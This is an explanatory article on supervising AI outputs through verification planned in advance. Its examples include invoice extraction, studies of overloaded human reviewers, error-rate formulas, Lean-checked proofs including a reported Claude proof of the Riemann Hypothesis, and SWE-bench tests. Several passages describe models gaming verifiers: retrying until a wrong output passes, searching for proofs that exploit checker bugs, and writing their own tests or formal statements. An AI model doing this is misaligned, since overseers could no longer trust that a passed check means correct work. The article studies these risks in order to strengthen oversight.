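# Supervising AI outputs indirectly through automatic verification planned in advance

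## Direct and indirect supervision of AI outputs

Supervising an AI output means determining whether it is good enough to use. The output may be an answer, a piece of code, a proof or a figure copied from a document, and today it usually comes from a language model. People supervise directly when a person examines the output itself and decides whether to accept it. They supervise indirectly when a person sets the criteria and the checking procedure in advance, and a machine applies them to each output. The machine can be an ordinary computer program or another language model.

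The *generator* is the model that produces the output. The *verifier* is any program or model that accepts, rejects or scores that output. The *specification* is a human-written statement of the requirements an acceptable output must meet. *Planned verification* means that people decide on the criteria, procedure and evidence for the check before the generator produces the output.

### One task supervised both ways

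Suppose a company receives 1,000 scanned supplier invoices a month, and a language model extracts the total from each. Under direct supervision, a clerk checks every extracted total against its invoice and accepts or corrects it.

Under indirect supervision, the accounts department writes down in advance the rules that a correct extraction must satisfy. The line items, plus tax and minus discounts, must sum to the extracted total. The currency must match the supplier's record, and the amount must not exceed the purchase order by more than 2%. A program applies these rules to all 1,000 invoices. Invoices that pass go to payment, and the rest go to the clerk, who also looks at a random sample of those that passed.

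The clerk still has work to do, and somebody had to know enough about invoices to write the rules. The rules also create a new kind of risk, because a mistake in a rule affects every invoice it applies to, while a clerk's lapse usually spoils only one.

The distinction has no settled name. The nearest common terms are those for a person's position relative to a loop, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual version: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Direct supervision is close to having a human in the loop. Indirect supervision overlaps with the other two positions, since the clerk handles exceptions and the department looks at overall results. But these terms don't specify whether anyone wrote down in advance what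 an acceptable output is, and a person can be "on the loop" with only a dashboard and intuition. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026), an essay about computer-checked mathematics, comes closer to the distinction in saying "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question."

### Why direct reading runs out

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before they join the main version. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early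 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The company coped mostly by having people read less of the code. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

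These results come from one company, where AI budgets were unlimited and developers chose when to adopt the tools. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although He and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects. Open-source projects show a weaker version of the pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in a large set of AI repositories, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on how they wrote it.

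Errors that reviewers miss while reading are harder to address than a shortage of reviewers, which a company could in principle fix by hiring more. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on a task very similar to the invoice example. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the value was correct. They had prepared the values by hand, so they knew which ones were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables, and the scoring covered the last seven, four of which had a wrong value.

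How often people caught an error depended heavily on its kind:

- They caught 82% of digit errors, such as two confused digits.
- They caught about 77% of values that were in the table but belonged to another year or another category of emissions.
- They caught 31% of values that were wrong only under the task's rules about what counts as a valid figure, although those rules stood at the bottom of every screen.

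Offering a bonus to the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. When participants had to type in the right value after flagging a wrong one, they flagged fewer values and missed more errors, but they also made fewer needless corrections. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes a study with a somewhat similar finding, in which teachers who called themselves technologically confident were among the least likely to challenge a harsh AI-generated grade.

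The experiment is a limited guide to office work. The participants were crowdworkers rather than accountants, and there was no comparison group that worked without AI suggestions. More than half of the scored values were wrong, which no company would tolerate from an extraction tool, and people could well pay less attention when errors are rare.

Presenting the output better has not clearly solved the problem either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people who supervised a model operating a web browser. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong result despite the supervision. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the model's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy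 did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right. Each study had only twelve participants, so a moderate gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

None of this is unique to AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a manuscript, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that human oversight is another verification stage whose reliability someone has to establish. That seems right, and it means that an imperfect automatic verifier should be compared with the usual alternative, which is an imperfect reader or no reader at all.

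### The parts of a planned verifier

A planned verifier has a specification, a body of evidence, a decision rule and a route to a person. Each can fail separately.

The specification matters most where correctness depends on a convention that is not visible in the output, because a verifier cannot reliably enforce a rule it hasn't been given. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this with short Python functions, each with one planted bug. In one set, each bug violated only an industry convention. For instance, an insurance function divided an annual premium by a fixed 365 days where the convention calls for the actual number of days. Four reviewing models caught between 0% and 100% of such bugs, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. Each set contained only five functions, so the percentages are rough.

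People can't always write the rules down in advance. In the browser studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people's idea of a correct result often shifted while the model was working. For such tasks, planned verification can cover only the requirements people can state beforehand, and they have to check the rest through direct supervision.

The evidence is whatever the verifier can consult when it reaches a verdict. A program that receives only the extracted total can check that it is a positive number and little else. If it also receives the line items, it can check that they add up to the total. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much this matters when the reviewer is a model. The model checked a brief on three companies' finances and could look up the original statements one line at a time, with nine lookups covering everything. With only one lookup, it caught a third of the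 planted errors, even though it picked the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would.

The decision rule turns findings into a verdict. The accounts department might require an invoice to pass every test, or only to reach a minimum total score. A third verdict, "undecided", is useful for cases such as an illegible scan, which the verifier would otherwise have to accept or reject without enough information. The route to a person determines who receives the rejected and undecided cases, and how many accepted cases a person also checks. Without a route, a rejection either blocks the work or makes the generator retry until an output passes.

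Verifiers range from program-based to model-based. A *program-based verifier* follows fixed rules, such as the invoice arithmetic, and always gives the same verdict on the same input. A *model-based verifier* uses a language model, which can handle a question like "does this invoice describe work that the contract covers?" but may misread the invoice, the contract or the question. Many practical systems mix the two. For example, a model reads the line items off the scan and a program adds them up. The program adds exactly, but the total can still be wrong if the model misreads a line item.

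These verifiers are all planned, in that people settled the criteria before the output existed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument about coding tools, value software tests because a test encodes a requirement once and saves people from checking it repeatedly. They add that tests stop being independent evidence if the same AI writes them together with the code. The same worry applies to an *improvised self-check*, a check that the generator devises for its own output during the task. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that such checks are nearly universal among coding agents and leave many errors in place.

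### When checking costs less than producing

Indirect supervision is most attractive when checking an output takes much less work than producing it. Sudoku is the standard example. A solved grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once in every row, column and 3-by-3 box, and must keep the digits the puzzle started with. A short program can check this in a few hundred steps by going through the 27 groups of nine cells and comparing the grid with the original clues.

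Finding the solution takes a search. With 50 empty cells, there are 9^50 (about 5 × 10^47) ways to fill them in before the rules narrow the choice. Good methods quickly discard almost all of these, and a computer can easily solve an ordinary puzzle. As grids get larger, however, the work of checking a solution grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells, while the work of finding one grows much faster for every known method that solves all puzzles. The check also needs no information about how the solver found its answer, so it gives the same result for a lucky guess as for a careful deduction.

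In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) classes sudoku solutions as easy to verify, along with whether code passes a particular test, but classes whether code fulfils its specification as hard to verify. People usually want code that fulfils its specification, but settle for code that passes a particular test.

*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists extracting a number from a document, along with translation, as a task where checking takes nearly as much work as doing, since the checker has to open the document, find the table and read the number again. Invoices are a partial exception because they contain redundant information. If the model misreads a digit in the total, the line items no longer add up to it, and a program can detect the mismatch with little computation. But if the scan includes an old quotation stapled behind the invoice, the model may take the total from that, and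 the quotation's own line items also add up. The check tests only whether the figures are consistent, so it can pass a total that isn't the amount owed.

For tasks without such redundancy, *LLM's Verification Problem* calls it circular to have one model check another. This is probably too strong. A second reading that takes as much work as the first still provides information if its mistakes differ from those of the first, although one has to measure how much they differ.

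### Error rates and what a pass is worth

A verifier's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. These measures also apply to people. In the emissions experiment, participants had a false acceptance rate of 18% for digit errors and 69% for violations of the task's rules.

Anyone who uses the accepted outputs needs a different number, the *pass reliability*, which is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. It depends on the two error rates and also on how many of the incoming outputs were correct to begin with. If p is the share of outputs that are correct, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate, then

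pass reliability = p(1 − r) ÷ (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a).

A verifier with a false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 10% might check 1,000 outputs from a generator that is right 70% of the time, and then 1,000 outputs on a harder task, where the generator is right 20% of the time.

| | 70% correct | 20% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 700 | 200 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 665 | 190 |
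| Wrong outputs | 300 | 800 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 | 80 |
| All outputs accepted | 695 | 270 |
| Pass reliability | 95.7% | 70.4% |

The verifier is equally good in both columns. On the harder task, nearly three in ten of the outputs it passes are wrong, because many more of the outputs it checks are wrong. Pass reliability measured on easy tasks therefore does not apply to hard ones.

The formula also shows that, on the harder task, reducing false acceptances can raise pass reliability far more than reducing false rejections. If the verifier never rejected a correct output, pass reliability would rise only from 70.4% to 71.4%. Restoring it to 95.7% would require cutting the false acceptance rate from 10% to about 1.1%. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong answer will pass. If a generator cannot do a task but is allowed ten attempts, and each wrong attempt has an independent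 10% chance of passing, the chance that a wrong answer gets through is about 65%.

To measure these rates, people need *reference labels*, verdicts that they treat as true. Labels can come from experts, from a stronger check, or from construction, as when researchers plant errors themselves. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used two of these methods to test a model that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Human researchers examined 316 mistakes the model had flagged and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. The researchers also inserted 90 mistakes into papers, and the model found 60% of them. For someone deciding whether to rely on a paper that passes the model's check, the 40% it missed matters more than the 83.2%.

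Reference labels also contain errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a comparison in which an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. Planted errors avoid this problem, but *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that they only measure detection of the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

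### Auditing a verifier by sampling

People can also estimate pass reliability without knowing either error rate. They directly supervise a small random sample of accepted outputs, examining each one closely and counting those that are wrong.

Suppose an auditor examines 300 randomly drawn passes and finds no wrong output. If the true share of wrong passes were q, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be (1 − q)^300. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the passes are wrong. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the same bound, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. One wrong output among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

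The size of the sample does not depend on how many outputs the verifier handles. Three hundred passes support the same bound whether they come from ten thousand invoices or ten million, which is much of why indirect supervision can scale to more outputs than people could read. Tighter bounds do require larger samples, and showing that at most 0.1% of passes are wrong takes about 3,000 sampled passes with no errors.

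The bound assumes that the draws are independent and that the auditor reaches a verdict on every one. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, found no errors in 178 claims from an AI code-review system, but did not accept these assumptions for the study's data and so did not present the rule-of-three figure as an upper bound. Invoices can also violate independence, since 300 passes from one supplier with one layout are closer to one repeated observation than to 300 separate ones. A sample describes only the period it came from, so a new model or group of suppliers requires a new audit. The sample also doesn't measure false rejections, which require a separate sample of rejected outputs.

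Auditors also miss errors. If they notice only a fraction d of the wrong outputs they check, finding none in a sample of 300 bounds the share of wrong passes at about 1% divided by d. That bound is 1.2% at the 82% detection rate that Beck and colleagues measured for digit errors, and 3.2% at the 31% they measured for errors against the rules. An auditor who ignored missed errors would report 1%. Auditors of a small sample may catch more errors than those participants did, because they can spend far longer on each item and can consult the contract or telephone the supplier.

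## Mathematical proofs checked by the Lean program

Mathematical proofs suit indirect supervision unusually well, because mathematicians settled the rules for a valid step long before language models began writing proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write proofs as code, and a program checks every step against those rules. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit formed in 2023, now works on improving it, according to its *About* page. Most proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

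### From a formal statement to a verdict

The example below begins with a definition. The theorem after it takes two lines, one for the statement and one for the proof.

```lean
def IsOdd (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℕ, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_add_two (n : ℕ) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n + 2) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h; exact ⟨k + 1, by omega⟩
```

Under the definition, a natural number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. The theorem states that if n is odd, then n + 2 is odd, and `h` names the assumption that n is odd. The proof takes the k from this assumption and uses k + 1 as the matching number for n + 2. `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, then proves the one remaining equation, n + 2 = 2(k + 1) + 1.

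If the proof had used k + 2, the equation would have been n + 2 = 2(k + 2) + 1. The right-hand side equals n + 4, so `omega` would fail and Lean would reject the proof. An introductory talk by de Moura (2025) goes through the same steps: a definition of odd numbers, a first theorem, a proof and an incorrect proof.

Lean represents each statement as a type, the notion that ordinary programming languages use to distinguish numbers from text. A proof is an object of that type. Commands such as `omega` can use any method to find and build the object. The *kernel*, a small part of Lean, then checks that the finished object has the statement's type. If it does, Lean accepts the theorem.

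It therefore doesn't matter how the proof came about. De Moura writes in his slides, "You only need to trust the small kernel." As long as the kernel works, a faulty command or a language model that guesses can waste time, but it can't get an invalid proof accepted.

### What people read and what they can skip

To know what the example proves, readers need the definition and the first line of the theorem. They can skip the last line, however long or strange it is, because the kernel has checked it.

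Reviewers can't skip the definition of `IsOdd`. If its author had typed `n = 2 * k` by mistake, the same proof would still pass, but the theorem would be about even numbers under the name "odd". The kernel can't detect this, because `IsOdd` is only a label.

Research-level statements use definitions that depend on further definitions, so this reading can extend through many layers. In practice, people usually stop at Mathlib definitions that many others have worked with. An error in one of those tends to get noticed because familiar theorems can no longer be proved from it.

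A reader also needs to know what the proof assumes. Lean proofs built on Mathlib normally rely on three standard *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one lets mathematicians choose an element from any non-empty collection, and one lets them treat related objects as equal when they group them together. Anyone can add further axioms to a file. The kernel would accept a proof of a famous conjecture even if its author had added that conjecture as an axiom, which would make the proof worthless.

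The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. It lets people write down a statement before they can prove it, or work on the rest of an argument first. The American Institute of Mathematics, for instance, has a list of open problems in Lean in which the entry for the Riemann Hypothesis is a single line:

```lean
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

Lean compiles a proof containing `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, with a warning. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a `sorry` deep inside a long proof leaves everything that builds on it unproved. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including any `sorry` in its own proof or in the results it depends on. noze also warns about shortcuts such as `native_decide`, which use Lean's compiler for part of the checking, so people have to trust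 that much larger program as well.

Lean is thus an unusually complete planned verifier. The formal statement is the specification, the proof is the evidence, and the decision rule is to accept the proof if Lean's kernel accepts it and the list of axioms it uses contains nothing unexpected. People then only have to read the statement, its definitions and that list.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

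In 1859 Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann Hypothesis, which states that the zeros of the zeta function occur only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model.

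He published the proof itself only as Lean code. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. At one line per second, a person would need about 200 days without sleep to read it. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* says the code was seven times the size of Mathlib and that only one file contained any comments.

Alpöge, who announced the result, could not at first supervise all of Claude's work directly. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He wrote that his own account of them "might make zero sense", but that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

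The Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement the next day, endorsed by Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports the library. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof and certifying both it and the formal statement. According to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, dozens of people had independently built the library without errors and obtained the same proof file.

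Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of his own checks. The table combines the joint statement's results with Sutherland's, as reported by HeadTopics and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026).

| Check | Problem it could expose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | Code that fails on other people's machines | No errors |
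| Replaying the files through Lean's own kernel | Invalid steps that got past the surrounding software | Accepted |
| nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, another separate checker | The same | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, a checker written in Lean | The same | Accepted, five files only after a second run |
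| Two tools that compare statements | A theorem that differs from Mathlib's version | Statements match |
| Listing the axioms | Hidden assumptions | Only the three standard ones |

The five files that needed a second run with lean4lean had hit a limit on computing steps, and they passed once Sutherland raised it. When a checker runs out of steps, its result is better described as "undecided" than "rejected", because it has not found a mistake.

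Mint reports that the separate checkers received an export of the statements and proofs in a form that cannot run anything, rather than Alpöge's source files. Lean source code can run commands while it compiles, so a malicious file could in principle interfere with the check. Some checks were unfinished when the communities announced their verdict. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two were still running on 22 November, including a pass of Lean's own kernel over the full export.

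### Who checked the formal statement

On the day of the announcement, Hindustan Times noted that Lean could not confirm that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis, and expected the review to take weeks. Most of the work of checking this was already done, because people had written the formal statement well before the proof existed. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis.

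Their definition requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part 1/2, apart from the negative even integers and the point 1. The exception for 1 looks odd to a mathematician because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one. A person has to notice and understand details like this, because no checker can determine whether an exception belongs in the statement.

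There is good reason to trust the definitions the statement relies on, because Loeffler and Stoll used the same body of theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result on prime numbers in arithmetic progressions. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have interfered with that proof. In November 2026 the remaining question was whether Alpöge's theorem was identical to the one in Mathlib. A program can answer that, and the two comparison tools did so within a day.

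Sutherland also checked whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If the formal version were accidentally weaker than the hypothesis, those statements should not follow from it.

The file's five main theorems cover the classical hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. According to unwire.hk, they do not cover the broader classes of functions for which mathematicians conjecture the same thing. A newspaper reader could easily take "the generalised hypothesis" to mean more than the code proves, but can check the formal statement to see exactly what was proved.

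### What happened to the proof afterwards

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, again written by Claude. One has about 300,000 lines of code and a guide for readers, and the other has about 76,000 lines. ITHome reports that neither contains a `sorry` and that both use only the three standard axioms. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one. *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day, and that Sutherland's checks were also favourable.

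The rewrite gives some extra protection against a bug in the checkers. If the original passed only because one of its 17 million lines triggered a bug, a rewritten proof would probably not trigger the same one. The protection is partial because the team carried over much of the background material from the original, though it replaced some parts with new arguments.

The shorter versions also show that the length of a machine-written proof is a poor guide to its difficulty. Alpöge's announcement had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and several newspapers repeated the figure. On 23 November he said it had been a joke and apologised. The joke did not affect the code, which anyone could download and check.

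Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by the start of December people had raised points about terminology and technical details, but no one had documented a fundamental error. Rubinstein had published a 15-step explanation of the main argument. Two longer expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, had also appeared, but AI had contributed heavily to both and no one had completed an independent human review of either.

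The kernel can establish that a proof is correct without anyone understanding it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, and its president said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

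On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced a follow-up result with a less complete certificate, extending the method to a further class of zeta functions. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles and that it relies on three openly declared extra axioms, each standing for a theorem from the existing literature. Root.cz points out that someone still has to verify that these axioms match the theorems they cite. The kernel has checked only that the extension follows if the three axioms are true. This may still be useful, and experts have only three readable statements left to verify.

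### OpenAI's releases and the problem of new statements

The Riemann Hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already contained its formal statement. Most research results have no formal statement there. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that an internal version of its model Astra had found, in fields ranging from group theory to quantum complexity. OpenAI estimates that the text the model generated to find all ten would cost roughly $2,000 at its prices for outside users. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and the model formalised each argument in Lean.

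Few mathematicians could judge proofs in all of these fields, and ten teams of referees would cost far more than $2,000. With Lean certificates, reviewers can concentrate on the ten statements. Following noze's account of the release, they can list the axioms of each main theorem, look for a `sorry` or a shortcut that bypasses the kernel, and then compare the formal statement with the claim in the manuscript's title.

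The last step still takes expertise. One of the ten results determines the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centroid, or centre of mass, is the only point in its interior with whole-number coordinates. If the formal definition of such a body accidentally required it to be symmetric about that point, the claimed upper bound would follow from a theorem Hermann Minkowski proved in the nineteenth century. The kernel would accept the proof, and the certificate would look the same as one for the real result. A reader would need to know the subject well enough to notice that the definition shouldn't require symmetry.

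Wang and colleagues' concern about an AI that writes the tests for its own code also applies to formal statements. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, it has in effect written its own specification, and planned verification begins only when a person has compared the statement with the intended claim. OpenAI says that its staff helped with the formalisation and that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs.

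In October 2026 OpenAI released a far larger collection of 722 manuscripts, only some of which came with Lean proofs. To check a result that has a Lean proof, an expert reads the formal statement, the definitions and the axioms, which may take an afternoon. To check the others, someone has to follow the whole argument or rely on a language model that grades written proofs and can be wrong. But a Lean proof establishes only its formal statement. The manuscript's introduction may claim more, and its explanation of the proof may contain mistakes that the Lean version doesn't have.

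### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Logicians and programmers call a formal statement *faithful* if it means what its author intended. A Lean certificate is most likely to mislead when the statement is unfaithful, and Lean gives no warning because everything still compiles.

Even a small omission can change what a formal statement means. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2", then 2 is a counterexample, and a model asked to settle the conjecture could return a valid disproof of the misstated version. People would probably notice this mistake, because a two-line disproof of a famous conjecture is suspicious. They are less likely to question a mistake that makes an expected theorem easier to prove.

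Lean's conventions can also mislead readers. Subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number in Lean, so 3 − 5 is 0, and dividing by 0 also gives 0. This makes n − (n + 1) = 0 a theorem about Lean's natural numbers, although in school arithmetic the answer would be −1. These conventions make proofs easier to write, and experienced users know to look out for them, but someone who learned mathematics from textbooks and is reading a formal statement for the first time may not.

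An exchange on the Lean community's forum shows how a placeholder in a definition can undermine a claim. *MENTA v6* (González, May 2025) announced a complete formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis and described it as verified without `sorry`. Five minutes later another member replied by quoting a line of the code labelled, in Spanish, as a stub of the zeta function, meaning a stand-in for the real definition. Searching the code for `sorry` won't reveal that a theorem is about a stub rather than the zeta function, because Lean accepts a stub as a complete definition.

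People can reduce this risk by settling the formal statement before anyone attempts the proof. A *challenge file* contains that statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The Comparator tool then checks whether a submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. In a discussion of how to handle claimed proofs, one member of the Lean community argued that such files would help because they give submitters and reviewers a clear target. Otherwise, reviewers must check each submission for changes to the theorem or added axioms.

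The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* deals with more basic obstacles. It asks authors to publish their code as a project that records the exact versions of Lean and every library, so that others can compile the same code. It also asks whether the compiler is checking the proof at all. A file in the project that isn't compiled produces no errors, however bad its contents.

With a challenge file, people can check that the formal statement is faithful before there is a result anyone hopes to confirm, and many people can examine the same statement instead of a new one with each submission. Someone still has to write the statement correctly, which is clearly worth the effort for a well-known conjecture. But for a minor lemma in a new theory, writing and reviewing the statement may take longer than finding the proof.

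### When the checker has a bug

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. In July 2026 Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the conjecture, and so did a second checker. The fault in this case was in the checking software.

A kernel bug is harder to allow for than the errors of most verifiers. A test suite that misses 10% of wrong programs today will miss about 10% of similar ones tomorrow, so people can measure the rate and allow for it. A kernel may check every ordinary proof correctly for years and still have a bug that makes it accept an invalid one. If the bug lets someone prove a contradiction, they can prove any statement, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. A clean record on ordinary proofs is therefore weak evidence about a proof that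 exploits the bug, whether by accident or by design.

Bugs in Lean matter more when models write the proofs. People usually have an argument in mind before they turn to Lean, and are unlikely to stumble on an obscure bug. A model that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes is in effect searching for anything Lean will accept, which could include invalid proofs that pass because of a bug.

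The main protection is to use several kernels written by different people. In June, Lean FRO (2026) published a list of kernels with the reference kernel in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. It invites anyone to submit another. Only one kernel needs to reject an invalid proof for the problem to be noticed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reasoning, that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

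The Collatz case shows the limits of that argument, since two checkers accepted the same invalid proof. Programs in different languages can still share a mistake if their programmers followed the same description of the rules, or if one programmer used another's program as a model. Two language models reviewing the same work can also share mistakes. If every kernel must accept a proof, adding another kernel can still only make a false acceptance less likely, but it can also cause an occasional false alarm or undecided case, such as lean4lean's five files.

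Another approach is to prove that a checker is correct. Mint reports that con-leche and con-ron, both of which accepted the Riemann proof, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect one. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a long record without failures, and it addresses flaws that testing tends to miss. The guarantee still depends on a formal description of Lean's rules that people have to get right, and on the compiler and hardware used to run the checker.

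Kernel bugs are easier to recover from than most mistakes in supervision. If a clerk has been misreading invoices, someone has to read them again. Because an exported proof remains available in full, people can run it through a repaired or newly written kernel at any time. For the Riemann Hypothesis, con-leche did this in about three minutes.

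## Code checked by tests written in advance

Most software has no formal statement for a program like Lean to check. Programmers instead run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the ones they expect. Each comparison is a *test*, and a collection of them is a *test suite*. A test suite is also a specification, but usually a weaker one than a Lean theorem, which can cover every natural number. Code can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs the tests don't include.

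### How SWE-bench turns an old repair into a verifier

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a widely used set of tasks for comparing how well models repair software. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each one starts from a problem that programmers have already fixed:

1. The researchers take an *issue*, which is a report of a bug or a missing feature, and the pull request that resolved it.
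2. They restore the project's code to its state before the fix and set aside the tests that came with the pull request.
3. The model receives the issue text and the old code, but not the tests, and writes a *patch*, a proposed change to the code.
4. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group failed before the human fix and passed after it, which shows whether the patch solves the problem. The other group passed both before and after, which shows whether the patch has broken something else.
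5. The patch passes only if every test passes.

Nobody has to read the patch, and the same tests work for any number of models. The human fix is guaranteed to pass, so the tests allow at least one correct solution. Other correct solutions may still fail, and wrong ones may pass, because the original programmers wrote the tests for one particular fix whose details they already knew.

### Two ways for a test suite to be wrong

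Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value or, if the list has an even number of values, the average of the two middle ones. The code below shows the function a model submits, followed by the two-line test suite.

```python
def median(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[len(numbers) // 2]

assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([7]) == 7
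```

The function sorts the list and returns the value halfway along. It passes both tests because both lists have an odd number of values. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, although the median is 2.5. One test with an even number of values would have prevented this false acceptance.

Now suppose the task is to return the distinct customer names in a list of orders.

```python
def distinct(names):
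    return sorted(set(names))

assert distinct(["Ito", "Diaz", "Ito"]) == ["Ito", "Diaz"]
```

The function returns Diaz and Ito, the right names in alphabetical order. The test requires order of first appearance, which the task didn't specify, so it rejects a correct function. Sorting both lists before comparing them would remove this accidental requirement.

Real test suites contain the same kind of mistake. One of the original tests behind *SIExBench* (2026), a set of tasks about code that leaks sensitive information, required the program to replace credentials with exactly three asterisks, though four would hide a password just as well. The researchers rewrote such tests, and two of the researchers independently checked that each rewrite still tested for the leak and dropped only the incidental detail.

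### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Unfair tests were a known problem in the original SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI described a task whose tests passed only if the code gave a warning in the exact words that the programmers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see. The company hired software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers of new models then routinely reported scores on it.

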